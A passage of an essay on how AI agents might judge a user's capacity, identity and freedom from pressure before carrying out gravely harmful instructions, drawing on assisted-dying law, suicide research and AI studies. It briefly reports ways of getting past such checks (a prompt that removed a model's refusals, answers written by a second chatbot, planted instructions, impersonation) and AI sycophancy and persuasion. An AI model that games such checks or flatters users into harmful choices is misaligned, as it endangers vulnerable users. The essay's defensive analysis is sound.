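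Hannah van Kolfschooten, a researcher at the University of Amsterdam, is more concerned about responsibility. A doctor answers for a mistaken assessment, but she points out in *The 'Sarco Suicide Pod' and Beyond* that responsibility for software's mistakes could be divided between the manufacturer, the healthcare provider and even the patient. She also thinks automated assessment could weaken the patient's right to individual attention. Psychiatrists' objections are harder to weigh because Farrant's article reports them only through Nitschke, who said he had not found a single psychiatrist who thought automated assessment was a good idea.

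Other commentators think software could help without making the decision. James Giordano, a neuroethicist at Georgetown University, suggested to proto.life that it could inform the clinician by estimating a patient's risk of suicide from their history and showing the patient how likely their circumstances were to improve. *Ethical considerations for the use of artificial intelligence in medical decision making* likewise concludes that AI could assist with capacity assessments but is unlikely to replace human evaluators soon.

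### What a model can learn from an interview

*Automated Multiple Mini Interview (MMI) Scoring* (2026) tested how well language models score short interviews used in competitive selection. One model prepared the transcript, and several others each scored a single criterion, such as a particular soft skill. With a leading model, this arrangement was as reliable as human experts. A developer could test capacity the same way, with separate models scoring the user's understanding, appreciation and reasoning. The separate scores would show which ability was in doubt. The study's system is meant to support interviewers, not replace them.

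A closer comparison is *Using Large Language Models to Measure Symptom Severity in Patients At Risk* (2025), in which a model used transcripts of clinical interviews to rate the symptoms of people at high risk of psychosis. Without special training or worked examples, it agreed with human raters about as closely as they agreed with each other. It could also assess interviews in languages other than English, which might help applicants whose doctor does not speak their language. But severe symptoms are not the same as incapacity, since a person can hear voices and still make a sound decision about a transfer.

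The model usually did better with interviews that followed a set list of topics than with open conversations. In open conversations, it tended to underestimate the severity of symptoms people did not mention, especially mood problems and symptoms such as hallucinations. An AI agent that just lets its user talk could likewise mistake silence about depression for good health. The agent would need to ask about mood directly, but a user who wanted the instruction carried out could still deny feeling low.

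The same study suggests that transcripts carry little information about symptoms that an assessor has to see in a patient's movements or mannerisms. *Benchmarking Generative AI for Scoring Medical Student Interviews* (2025) used a text-based method to score 26 items on a 28-item scale of interviewing skills, but pacing and non-verbal behaviour required other kinds of data. In a capacity assessment, a transcript could also miss slurred speech, a long pause before each answer, or a glance at somebody off camera.

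A developer who adds video may catch more drowsy or intoxicated users, but may also fail more people because of a facial tic or a strong accent. The MMI study deliberately used only text to avoid biases that come from how people look and sound.

Video would not supply the person's history either. If the depressed man says he went bankrupt, a model that has only his word for it cannot detect that this is false. A more capable model would have the same limit, because the information is not in the conversation. An agent with access to the man's bank balance could discover the error, and in that respect might have better information than a psychiatrist who meets him once.

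Even a long, adaptive interview may not reveal whether an instruction fits the person's character. *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (2026) reports on interviews with 46 people, each of whom also made 25 decisions. When the interviewer adapted its follow-up questions to the person's answers, a model could infer their personality more accurately but could not predict their decisions any better. An agent may therefore infer its user's personality fairly well and still be wrong about what he would normally do with his savings. If an instruction surprises the agent, that is a reason to ask about it, but it proves little about the user's capacity.

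### What a validation study would need

James Hughes, who directs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, told proto.life that diagnostic software has generally outperformed individual doctors. Researchers can check a program that detects cancer against a biopsy, but they have no equivalent for capacity. Beale, Lee-Davey and colleagues report in *Mental capacity in practice part 1* that there are significant problems in understanding and applying the Mental Capacity Act more than 15 years after it came into force. Researchers would therefore have to create a reference standard before they could measure a program against it.

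Nitschke plans to compare his program with an experienced psychiatrist and to check that it gives the same result when someone repeats the test. Given his opinion of psychiatrists, this is an odd standard, and it could favor the wrong program because clinicians often misjudge capacity. In the earlier figures for 1,000 hospital patients, about 260 lacked capacity. Clinicians missed 151 of them and wrongly judged that 39 others lacked it. The table compares three hypothetical programs with those clinicians.

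| Program | Patients on whom it agrees with the clinicians | Patients without capacity whom it passes |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 810 | 0 |
| Passes everyone | 852 | 260 |
| Copies the clinicians | 1,000 | 151 |

The perfect program ranks last. A measure that corrects for chance agreement, such as kappa, would reveal the flaw in the program that passes everyone, but it would still give the highest possible score to the one that copies the clinicians' mistakes.

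A better reference would be a panel of experienced assessors who each interview the applicant separately, can read medical records and speak to relatives, and do not know the program's result. The researchers should also report how often the panel members disagree, since nobody can fairly count those cases as the program's errors. The applicants should include people with depression or early dementia who speak fluently, because almost any test can tell healthy volunteers from obviously confused patients.

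The study would also have to be large. If 300 people who lack capacity take the test and none passes, researchers can be about 95% confident that it wrongly passes fewer than 1% of such people. To find 300, they would need to assess more than 1,100 hospital patients, or more than 10,000 healthy older people. Measuring the error rate as precisely for a particular group, such as people answering in a second language, would take another 300 people from that group who lack capacity. Researchers would also need many people with capacity from each group to find out whether the test wrongly fails some groups more often. Nitschke accepts that cultural bias could skew the results, but detecting it would take samples this large.

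Capacity tests for AI agents can be checked with one kind of evidence that is unavailable for assisted dying. A developer could hold a transfer for a month after the user passed the test, then ask whether they still wanted to make it. If many users changed their minds, that would suggest the test was too easy. This evidence would not be conclusive, because people with full capacity also change their minds, and some people will stand by a decision they were never competent to make.

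### Applicants who prepare, and models that help them

The three original questions are public, so anyone can prepare for them. Preparation can be legitimate when the test measures understanding, because a user who, to pass the test, reads about the dangers of stopping his medicine then understands them. It is a problem for questions about appreciation and reasoning, where the answer matters only as a sign of what the person really believes. A man who thinks he was never ill can learn to say "I could get very ill" without believing it.

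Allowing repeated attempts makes a wrongful pass more likely. The structured interview that did best among hospital patients still passed about 19% of those who lacked capacity. If attempts were independent, a user with a 19% chance of wrongly passing each one would have a 47% chance of passing at least once in three. The figure would be lower if the same delusion showed up every time, as it might, but a user who worked out why he had failed could do better on the next attempt. An agent therefore has to count earlier failures, though a user can avoid this by switching to another agent.

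Changing the questions helps more in a memory test than in a capacity interview. Learning one list of facts does little to help someone remember the next, but a user can use the same good reason for giving away their savings in every version of the interview. Stocco (2026), in *Reliable detection and continuous monitoring of memory dysfunction in mild cognitive impairment*, describes a weekly eight-minute memory test that 51 older people took online, unsupervised, for up to a year. It detected mild cognitive impairment with up to 87% accuracy, and practice raised scores by only 0.2% per test. Such a test could alert an agent that a user's memory is getting worse. But it measures memory, not capacity, and the participants had no reason to cheat.

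Nitschke planned to run his test on its own processor, disconnected from the internet, to prevent hacking. An AI agent's user is usually at home with other software available. He can paste each question into a second chatbot and ask for a thoughtful reply, so the agent assesses the chatbot's reasoning instead of the user's. The second chatbot may not detect that it is helping someone pass a safety check, because a request to explain why a person might prefer to stop a medicine at once looks harmless. Requiring spoken answers with little time to prepare would make this harder, but would also disadvantage people who stammer or think slowly.

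Developers train agents to complete their users' tasks, so an agent may help its user pass the capacity test. The user, who sees the test as another form to complete before the transfer, could ask the agent to fill it in for him. He could also try to persuade the model giving the test to pass him, much as Yildirim's short added prompt eliminated DeepSeek 3.2's refusals of harmful tasks. A developer can reduce these risks by having the test given by a separate model that isn't responsible for completing the task and takes no instructions from the user.

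Coaching makes passing a capacity test less informative, but it doesn't weaken the evidence from a failure, because people who want approval have no reason to fail on purpose. If a user cannot say what will happen to his rent after he gives away his savings, the agent has good reason to hold the transfer, though the user may only be tired or struggling with the language. A perfect answer does not establish that he understands, because his software may have written it.

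## Whether the wish is the user's own: identity, pressure and influence

A capacity test assesses whoever is answering, so an agent also needs to know that this person is its user. A user who fully understands the decision may still be carrying out somebody else's wish. Existing technology can check identity fairly well, but nobody has a reliable way to check for pressure, even though assisted-dying assessors have been trying for almost three decades.

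### Who gave the instruction

An instruction to transfer a woman's savings might come from her son, who has picked up her unlocked phone, or from a thief who has taken over her account. It might also come from a stranger who planted it in an email or web page, since a model can mistake text it reads while working for an instruction from its user. Or the user may be a 14-year-old using a parent's account.

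No single check covers all of these cases. A password at the start of the day keeps out a thief who hasn't stolen it, but not the son. A face scan just before the transfer would stop the son too. In US government tests with good photographs, the best face-matching software wrongly rejects well under 1% of genuine users, even when set to very rarely confuse two strangers. But a scan doesn't protect against planted text if the user approves a screen without reading it, so the confirmation also has to show the amount and the recipient plainly.

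In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers tested experimental agents for two weeks. Some agents were vulnerable to impersonation and obeyed people who were not their owners. The setup did not follow the software's security recommendations, so the study shows that such failures happen but does not measure how often.

Payment companies are building a stronger form of proof. In Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, the user signs a "mandate" with a cryptographic key. If the user is present, the mandate covers a particular purchase at a particular price. If not, it sets limits on what the agent may buy later. Any change to the mandate invalidates the signature, so a bank can show afterwards what the user's key approved. A mandate signed in advance has the same weakness as an Oregon prescription, because the user may have lost capacity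 or come under pressure by the time the agent relies on it.

None of these checks shows that the user chose freely. A frightened woman can unlock her phone, look into the camera and sign the mandate while the person she is afraid of stands beside her. Deceived users can pass the checks too, as bank fraud shows. UK Finance, the trade body for British banks, counted £450.7 million in losses in 2024 from authorised push payment fraud, in which criminals trick people into sending the money themselves. Even a perfect identity check would have stopped very little of this, because the real customers made the payments.

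### Estimating age

An agent needs some idea of the user's age because a child's agreement to a grave harm is not normally valid consent. Software can estimate age from a photograph. In 2014 NIST, the US standards agency, reported that the most accurate algorithm it had tested was wrong by 4.3 years on average. Biometric Update's *Age estimation leaders emerge in NIST evaluation* reports that by October 2024 the leading algorithm's average error was about 2.75 years on application and border-crossing photographs.

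That is still too imprecise to tell a 17-year-old from an 18-year-old. If the errors followed a bell curve centred on the true age, about 39% of 17-year-olds would appear to be 18 or over. A "Challenge 25" check therefore accepts only people who appear to be at least 25 and asks everyone else for proof of age. Under the same assumption, it would accept about 1% of 17-year-olds but ask more than 90% of 20-year-olds for proof. Real results are similar. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* gives the lowest false positive rate (the share of minors accepted as adults) in this kind of check as 1.7%, plus or minus one percentage point, as of May 2026.

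OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) describes a model that predicts whether a ChatGPT account belongs to a minor. When the prediction is uncertain, ChatGPT defaults to its under-18 settings, which adults can leave by verifying their age. The announcement gives no error rates. The design still suits instructions that would gravely harm the user, because an adult mistaken for a teenager can correct the error with a document, though documents can't show whether someone is acting under pressure.

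### Coercion, undue influence and circumstances

*Freiwilligkeit bei Anfragen nach Suizidassistenz* (Braun, Henking and colleagues, 2026), a German review of voluntariness in requests for assisted suicide, sorts the pressure people put on each other into threats, offers, emotional pressure and persuasion. It borrows this scheme from research on psychiatric treatment and illustrates it with hypothetical examples, because hardly anyone has studied such pressure in assisted dying.

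One account, following the philosophers Robert Nozick and Alan Wertheimer, defines a threat as an announcement that the speaker will leave someone worse off than is morally acceptable unless that person complies. A nurse who says she will stop caring for a patient unless the patient asks to die is making a threat, and a request that results from it is coerced. But suppose a niece mentions, during a conversation about assisted dying, that she can no longer pay for her aunt's care. If the aunt has no moral right to the niece's money, this is not strictly a threat, so a check that looked only for threats would miss it, even though it could affect the aunt's decision just as much.

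Much of what such a check would miss is undue influence. Relatives might say how disappointed or exhausted they will be if they have to keep watching the patient suffer. A doctor might give a one-sided account of the options, or mention what other patients in the same position usually choose. Even offering assisted dying can put pressure on a patient. Victoria's law has barred health workers from raising it with patients who haven't asked about it, while a Canadian professional guideline tells doctors to raise it with patients who might qualify. Critics in Canada have objected to cases in which people applied for help such as a wheelchair ramp and heard about assisted dying instead.

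Influence is a matter of degree, and anyone who asks their family for advice is influenced to some extent, but the assessor still has to reach a yes-or-no verdict. Braun and colleagues add that people can exert pressure without meaning to, so an assessor should find out how the person experienced a remark as well as what the speaker intended.

The table applies these distinctions to a woman who tells an agent to give away her savings.

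| Source of the wish | Example | Is her consent valid? | What might reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coercion | Her carer says he will stop feeding her unless she pays him | No, if the threat made her do it | A private conversation, or a new payee |
| Undue influence | Her son tells her every evening that a loving mother would help him | Not if it overwhelmed her judgement | Asking who first suggested the gift, and what would happen if she said no |
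| Circumstances | She pays her daughter to look after her because she can get no other care | Disputed | Asking whether she would still do it if she had help |

### Whether poverty or lack of care makes a choice involuntary

Braun and colleagues cite news reports that several Canadians with chronic illnesses or disabilities asked for an assisted death because of poverty, poor housing or the threat of homelessness, and that some received one. Some ethicists regard these decisions as tragic but autonomous, and think they should be respected. Others argue that unjust conditions can coerce people much as a person can. *Assisted death in eating disorders*, a systematic review, reports that many countries do not count a request as voluntary if it results from pressure by health professionals, relatives or society in general.

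Britain's Department of Health and Social Care and Ministry of Justice also considered pressure that comes from no identifiable person, in their equality impact assessment of the 2026 bill. *Marginal groups more likely to be coerced into assisted suicide*, an article by the Christian Institute, a campaign group, quotes the assessment as saying that disabled people may be more susceptible to feeling like a burden and that the pressure does not necessarily come from other people. The article's title calls this coercion, but a feeling that nobody has caused on purpose is not coercion as Nozick and Wertheimer defined it.

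*Critique of autonomy‐based arguments against legalising assisted dying* (Petersen and Dige, 2022) sets out the main arguments that requests for assisted dying are not free. Iona Heath thinks it is impossible to ensure that a request is free of even slight coercion, because sick and disabled people so easily come to see themselves as an intolerable burden. Ole Hartling warns that a right to die may turn into a duty to die. The philosopher David Velleman argues that merely having the option has a drawback. Someone invited to dinner can no longer simply stay at home, since staying at home is now a decision that others may ask them to explain. Similarly, a patient who could ask to die may feel obliged to justify staying alive.

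Petersen and Dige reply that influence is a normal part of making decisions and is a problem only when it is coercive or otherwise wrong. Dying patients can also feel pressure to refuse life-prolonging treatment for the sake of their families, yet doctors respect such refusals. They answer Velleman by pointing out that most dying patients already face decisions about how to die, such as whether to accept artificial feeding. They also cite data from Oregon and the Netherlands in which vulnerable groups do not use assisted dying disproportionately, and suggest that this is because health professionals protect these groups.

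The comparison with refusing treatment is their best argument, although it could equally be a reason for doctors to look harder for pressure behind refusals. The data on vulnerable groups are less persuasive, because well-educated patients may be better at finding a willing doctor and completing the paperwork. Wealth also doesn't protect a patient from a greedy relative, who has more to gain if the patient is rich.

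A lack of good options cannot be enough to make consent invalid. A woman who has to choose between surgery and dying of a tumour has no good options, but surgeons rightly treat her consent as valid. Unlike a tumour, poverty and missing care are problems other people could do something about, which gives those people a strong reason to offer help first. But the woman who pays her daughter for care may still have really chosen to. If an agent finds her another source of care and she still wants to pay her daughter, or if there is no other source, blocking the payment would leave her with the same problem and less control over her own money.

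Legislators may still decide that the state should not offer death to people if it doesn't offer them decent care. Mullock suggests that the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, who wanted better health and social care before any change in the law, may have influenced some Labour MPs in the September vote. Someone can object to providing the service under present conditions and still believe that most individual requests would be voluntary.

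### How assessors look for pressure

Assessors mostly look for pressure by asking about it. Braun and colleagues recommend asking what role other people played in the decision and holding at least some of the conversations without relatives, even though relatives often support the patient. They also recommend having different people advise the patient, assess the request and assist with the death.

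Lawyers and clinicians have a similar problem with wills. *A Comprehensive Approach to Assessment of Testamentary Capacity* proposes asking questions such as "Is this your idea?" and "Did you feel pressure to do this?", and finding out whether the will changed recently and whether anyone expected the change. A frightened person can easily answer the direct questions falsely, so an agent should give more weight to facts it can check itself, for example that the user has never paid the recipient before, or that they changed their phone number and bank password in the same week.

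Private interviews are much harder for an agent to conduct. A doctor can ask the son to wait outside, but an agent can't tell whether he is sitting next to his mother or typing her answers. It could contact her again at a different time or by phone. This might help if the son visits only on Sundays, but it will not help if he lives with her.

An independent witness to a signature can confirm that nobody was physically forcing the person to sign, but does not know whether anyone had pressured them in the months before. Relatives know much more about that period, and there is usually one to ask. According to the Oregon Health Authority, among people who died under Oregon's Death with Dignity Act in 2025 and whose doctors knew whether they had told their family of the decision, about 94% had done so. However, the relative who is asked may also be the one applying the pressure.

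Training on coercion seems to be limited. *‘Too difficult’ or just too dangerous?*, a University of Strathclyde opinion piece opposed to assisted dying, says that Victoria's mandatory online course for assisted-dying providers takes six to eight hours, with about five minutes on coercion. *Assisted dying bill*, from the violence research group VISION, summarises proposals by Gene Feder, Elizabeth Cook and Sally McManus. They want specialist training in person and suggest that independent domestic abuse advocates could contribute to assessments. Domestic abuse has affected a quarter of women and about 14% of men in England and Wales, and the researchers warn that health professionals find it hard to detect coercive control, a pattern of behaviour that isolates someone and takes away their independence.

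Assessors can also overlook influence because their test leaves it out. *Mental capacity assessment in the multi-professional real world*, an interview study, quotes a clinical psychologist in England who said that assessors learn the elements of the Mental Capacity Act by rote and ignore undue influence because it isn't on the list. Another described people who meet every part of the test and manage money competently, "but they're still being ripped off". To protect them, professionals have to rely on the courts' inherent jurisdiction, a power judges hold independently of the Act. An agent's consent check built around the four abilities would have the same gap.

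Nobody knows how many coerced requests these methods catch. *Physician-assisted suicide*, a 2006 literature review, reported that the prevalence of coercion was unknown because researchers had not studied it, and Braun and colleagues found little more evidence twenty years later. *Examining assisted suicide and euthanasia through the lens of healthcare quality* describes assessing coercion as very challenging. The 2006 review describes an 85-year-old Oregon woman with cancer and worsening dementia whose psychiatrist believed that her family was pressuring her, but a psychologist then approved her request.

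### What the burden figures show

The best-known statistic on circumstantial pressure is the share of Oregon patients with a reported concern about being a burden. The Oregon Health Authority puts it at 39.8% in 2025, 41.3% in 2024 and 47.1% for 1998 to 2023 combined. More patients in 2025 had reported concerns about losing autonomy (89%), being less able to enjoy life (89%) and losing dignity (65%). Only 6% had a concern about the cost of treatment.

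The MP Naz Shah told a House of Commons committee that 43% of those who died in 2023 had said they chose to die because they felt they were a burden, as Parallel Parliament's *Terminally Ill Adults (End of Life) Bill (Third sitting) Debate* (2025) records. The data do not quite support this, because doctors report patients' concerns on a form, most patients have several, and nothing shows which one mattered most. The figure could also be too low, since the authority counts "don't know" as "no".

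It is also unclear whether concern about being a burden is becoming more common. BioEdge (2026), a bioethics news site, reports on a review by Ilora Finlay and two other British researchers, which found that this concern had become more common over 25 years, while doctors had known their patients for less and less time. But the figures for concern about being a burden in the last two years are below the long-run average. The Oregon Health Authority's figures do show that doctors have known their patients for less time, typically four weeks in 2025 compared with nine weeks for 1998 to 2023. BioEdge adds that the state destroys the source records after each annual report, so nobody can check what patients said.

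A woman who has supported other people all her life may hate the thought of needing support and feel like a burden without any pressure from others. Another woman may feel like a burden because her daughter sighs whenever she asks for a glass of water. A doctor would tick the same box for both women, so the form would not show where the feeling came from. Wilson Jones writes that this feeling can change dramatically even while the illness does not. An assessor could therefore ask the family what they think, arrange some help, and see whether the feeling lasts.

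### Why few cases come to light

Supporters of assisted dying reply that, after decades of practice, there are hardly any proven cases of coercion. Shah quoted written evidence from Dr Ahmedzai, a witness before the committee, who said he had studied reports from US and Australian jurisdictions and spoken to clinicians there. He was satisfied that external coercion "has never been reported or led to a prosecution". This is evidence against the most alarming predictions, because if relatives were openly forcing large numbers of patients to ask for death, someone would presumably have gone to the police. But "never reported" is too strong, given the Oregon psychiatrist who suspected family pressure.

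There could also be a fair number of real cases but few proven ones, because the person best placed to complain is dead. Their death was expected, their paperwork is in order, and the doctors who might have missed the pressure wrote the records. Abusers hide what they do, and the University of Strathclyde piece notes that victims may hide it too, for example out of loyalty. If 1% of the 3,691 people who have died under Oregon's Act (about 37) had been coerced, and each case had a 2% chance of ever being proved, there would be a 47% chance of no proven cases at all. The 1% and 2% are invented, so the example shows only that a clean record could not rule out coercion at that rate.

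Research on domestic abuse gives some reason to think that official inquiries miss it. Douglas (2026), in *Suicides and Claimed Suicides in the Context of Domestic and Family Violence*, reports that in a review of 1,172 suicides in Victoria, 24.5% of the people who died had experienced such violence, although other causes are hard to disentangle from it. In one English case, a coroner first attributed a woman's suicide to a breakup and the pressure of work and exams but, after a court reviewed that decision, found that she had died because of an emotionally abusive relationship. These deaths happened outside any assisted-dying procedure, so they do not show how many coerced patients are approved for assisted dying.

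Douglas also describes an Australian man who pleaded guilty to murdering his partner but said she had asked him to end her pain. She had a protection order against him at the time. The judge accepted that it was a mercy killing, although most of the evidence for her wish came from the man's own messages. An agent may face a milder version of this problem when a relative with access to the user's account tells it what the user wants. The relative's word is very weak evidence of the user's wish if the relative may also be pressuring the user.

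Someone who loses her savings survives and may complain, so a developer is more likely to learn of errors than an assisted-dying authority is. The British fraud figures exist because victims report their losses. But a mother who gave in to pressure from her son may never report him, and the developer would then record her transfer as a success.

### The AI as a source of influence

The agent itself may have helped form the wish. Before giving the instruction, a user might talk to it every night for months about her debts, health and children, giving it more attention than she gives most of her relatives.

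Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with its users and flatter them. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it had made the model too agreeable. The company explained in *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025) that the model had validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The update had done well in most tests, and the users who tried it before release seemed to like it.

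Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when the user described manipulating or deceiving someone. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, discussing a personal conflict with a sycophantic model made people surer that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. Participants also trusted that model more and rated its answers more highly. These conflicts were ordinary, and much less serious than a decision to give away one's savings. But if agreement makes people surer of what they already want to do, a user's firmness may partly reflect how often the agent has agreed with her. The Transluce tests of August 2026, in which even the newest models sometimes reinforced mania, suggest that developers have reduced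 but not solved this problem.

Some users also become emotionally attached to a chatbot. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it, which would have been more than a million people. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) followed 981 people for four weeks and found that those who used a chatbot more each day were lonelier and more dependent on it. Participants chose how much to use it, so lonely people may simply have used it more. Either way, the people who rely most on an agent's approval are likely to have few others around to disagree with it.

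Models can also change people's minds. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people. Additional training for persuasiveness increased a model's effect by up to 51%, and the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. The conversations were short and political, and the models had instructions to persuade. An ordinary agent has no such instructions, but it has far more time with its user and far more information about them.

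*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million everyday conversations with Claude for signs that they could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, for example by confirming a persecution story or by scripting a personal message that the user then seemed to send unchanged. Severe cases made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but were more common on personal subjects such as relationships. Users tended to give higher ratings to conversations with more potential for distortion. The rate of severe cases is low per conversation, but someone who talks to an agent several times a day has a thousand conversations within a year. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. Families who have sued chatbot developers after a suicide allege that the chatbots had this kind of influence.

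### Why a model that shaped the wish is a poor judge of it

Suppose a user has told an agent for weeks that his family only wants his money, and the agent has agreed. He then tells it to give everything to a stranger. If the same agent asks for his reasons, he will repeat the ones they developed together, clearly and consistently with the rest of the conversation. His answers will look like good evidence of reasoning, and the agent's earlier agreement will look like background fact.

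A model's habit of agreeing with the user can also affect its assessment of whether the wish is his own. A model that endorsed his suspicions last week is likely to endorse his conclusion today. Some evidence suggests that models also favor their own work. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found that GPT-4 and Llama 2 scored their own summaries higher than others that people considered equally good. Both models are now old, and grading a summary is much easier than judging a wish, so this is only a hint of what an agent might do when a user repeats the agent's own arguments back to it.

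For assisted dying, Braun and colleagues recommend separating advising, assessing and assisting. An agent normally does all three, so the same separation would be a partial solution here. A developer could give the assessment to a model that took no part in the conversations and interviews the user afresh. Another copy of the same model would have the same tendency to agree, so a different model would be better. But an assessor with no access to the earlier conversations cannot detect that the agent supplied the user's reasons. One model should probably interview the user without seeing the history, while another reads the history to find out where the idea came from.

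That history gives an agent an advantage over human assessors. A son's spoken remarks leave no record, but a developer can keep everything the agent has said to the user, if the user allows it. A reviewer can then check who first mentioned giving away the savings, how often the agent encouraged it, and whether it ever objected. Developers could make this check easier by adapting Victoria's rule against raising assisted dying, so that an agent would never be the first to suggest a gravely harmful action. The agent may still agree too readily once the user suggests one.

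## Waiting periods, repeated requests and withdrawal

A single interview can establish what a user wants today and why, but not whether they will still want it next week. To test whether the wish is stable, the agent can impose a waiting period after the instruction and ask again before acting. If the wish came from a quarrel or a manic episode that has since ended, the second answer may well be different.

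A wish that persists through a waiting period can still be invalid. A man who wrongly believes that he has bankrupted his family may believe it just as firmly in a month, and a son who asks his mother for money every evening can use the delay to wear her down. Waiting mainly helps by letting temporary states pass and by giving the user or someone close to them time to notice a mistake.

### Why legislatures have shortened the wait

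Since 2020, Oregon's Act has waived the 15-day wait for patients expected to die within 15 days of their first request, because for them the wait would amount to a refusal. The Oregon Health Authority counted 193 exemptions in 2025, or 30% of the patients who received prescriptions. Oregon Right to Life, a campaign group that opposes the Act, puts the share at 20% in 2020 and 29% in 2024. Doctors may be applying the exemption more loosely, or patients may be asking later in their illness. Either could also explain why the median time from first request to death was 24 days in 2025, compared with 39 days for 1998 to 2023. The group also reports that a 2025 bill proposed cutting the wait to 48 hours for everyone.

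Canada used to require ten days between a patient's signed request for an assisted death and the death itself, unless the patient was about to die or lose capacity. Justice Canada's *Legislative Background* explains that some patients refused medication during those days to stay lucid enough to give final consent. The justice minister told the House of Commons that the wait "caused suffering in people" who had made their decision before it began (openparliament.ca, 2020). In 2021 Parliament removed the wait for people whose natural death is reasonably foreseeable. Some of them can now die on the day they ask, and reviewers in Ontario have examined such deaths.

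The minister's two reasons are not equally strong. The suffering was real, but it came from combining the wait with the requirement for final consent. A patient who has to be lucid on the tenth day may have to refuse strong painkillers for the nine days before. Parliament also let these patients waive final consent in advance, which would have relieved much of the suffering even if the wait had stayed. The other reason, that patients have usually made up their minds long before they sign, is probably true, but a waiting period is meant for the few who have not.

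Canada's 90-day minimum for people who are not near death has a different purpose. According to Justice Canada, it gives practitioners time to find out whether the suffering has causes other than the illness, such as loneliness or lack of support, and whether any treatment or service could relieve it. An agent could likewise use a waiting period to look for alternatives to the harmful step.

### How much the will to live changes in dying patients

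Chochinov, Tataryn and colleagues (1999), in *Will to live in the terminally ill*, asked 168 cancer patients in palliative care to rate their will to live twice a day on a 100-millimetre line. The median change in a patient's rating was less than 10 millimetres, whether the ratings were 12 hours or 30 days apart. But each patient's largest change averaged 33 millimetres over 12 hours and 68 millimetres over 30 days. The main predictors of the ratings were depression, anxiety, shortness of breath and general well-being, and doctors can often improve these.

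Tataryn and Chochinov later sorted the patients by the overall trend in their ratings, according to Psychiatric News. In *Total suffering and will to live in persons with life-limiting diseases* (2025), Julião, Antunes and colleagues repeated the exercise with 107 patients in Portugal and Spain, who gave one rating a day for 30 days.

| Trend in will to live | Winnipeg patients | Portuguese and Spanish patients |
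|---|---|---|
| Stayed high | 58% | 54% |
| Stayed moderate | 11% | 17% |
| Stayed low | 3% | 4% |
| Fell | 18% | 22% |
| Rose | 10% | 3% |

In both studies, more patients lost the will to live than gained it. A waiting period for dying patients therefore can't depend on the wish to live returning with time, as it often does after a crisis. However, a low rating is not a request to die, and these patients had not necessarily made one. The trends also don't show short swings, because a patient whose rating drops sharply for a day and recovers can still count as stable.

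Patients also change their minds about treatment. Murali, Poco and Malhotra (2025), in *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill*, reviewed 25 studies of choices such as whether to have intensive care or where to die. In ten of the studies, at least half of the patients changed their preference. Among the better studies, the share of patients who changed was about seven percentage points higher for each additional time researchers asked.

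That association arises partly because every extra question is another chance to record a change. This is a problem for any check that treats a single different answer as a withdrawal. Suppose a user with a settled wish has a 5% chance of sounding doubtful on any given day. If an agent asks him on ten days and requires a firm answer each time, it has a 40% chance of wrongly refusing him. Two or three well-spaced questions are probably better than a daily one, and the agent should discuss a doubtful answer with the user before refusing.

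### How long suicidal crises last

Among people who are suicidal but not terminally ill, the most dangerous states are often short. In *Mapping the timescale of suicidal thinking* (2023), Coppersmith, Ryan and colleagues followed 105 adults with recent suicidal thoughts for 42 days, sometimes questioning them every ten minutes for an hour. Periods of elevated suicidal thinking lasted one to three hours on average. A person's intent to act predicted their later intent for only two or three hours, whereas their desire to die predicted later desire for about 20 hours. The estimates depended on how often the researchers asked. Periods of severe desire to die appeared to last 9.5 hours when the questions were hours apart, but 1.4 hours when they were ten minutes apart.

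Interviews after suicide attempts also suggest that many crises develop quickly. In *The duration of the suicidal process* (2009), 39 of 82 patients said that no more than ten minutes had passed between first thinking of suicide in that crisis and the attempt. Patients who had taken longer had stronger intent. *Duration of suicide process among suicide attempters*, by Kattimani, Sarkar and colleagues, found a median of 30 minutes in India. ScienceAlert reports a study in which most people had thought about suicide either for less than five minutes or for more than three hours. People may misjudge time in a crisis or misremember it afterwards, so the exact figures are uncertain. Still, even an overnight delay would outlast many of these crises. More than three-quarters of the 82 patients had been in contact with another person during the crisis, so there was often somebody who might have helped.

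Suicidal thoughts often return, though. In *Prevalence, Onset, and Course of Suicidal Behavior Among Adolescents and Young Adults*, a German study, two-thirds of the participants who had ever had suicidal thoughts reported having them for more than a year, and three-quarters had had more than one episode. Someone who makes a request on a terrible night and confirms it 15 days later may be having another. An agent that compares only the two answers would wrongly record a stable wish, so it should also ask how the user felt about the decision in between.

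Most people who survive a suicide attempt do not later die by suicide. *Attempters' Longterm Survival*, from Harvard's Means Matter, summarises a review of 90 studies in which about 7% eventually died by suicide, 23% made another attempt and survived, and 70% made no further attempt. *Substance Use Problems and Death of Despair in a 32-Year Follow-Up Study* (Niwhede, Berge and colleagues, 2025) puts the share who die by suicide at 2% to 13% across long-term studies. The risk is greatest early on. *Long-term risk factors for suicide in suicide attempters* (2020) followed 1,044 Swedish patients for 21 to 32 years, and 53% of the suicides occurred within the first five years. *Risk of subsequent self-harm, suicide attempts and suicide*, a study of young people treated in hospital for self-harm, found the highest risk in the first month.

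These figures are good evidence that a wish to die, even one strong enough to act on, is usually not permanent. They are weaker evidence that delay alone helps, because the people in these studies also received medical care and often support from their families. The studies also leave out everyone who died at the first attempt, whose wish to die may have been more lasting.

### Handgun waiting periods

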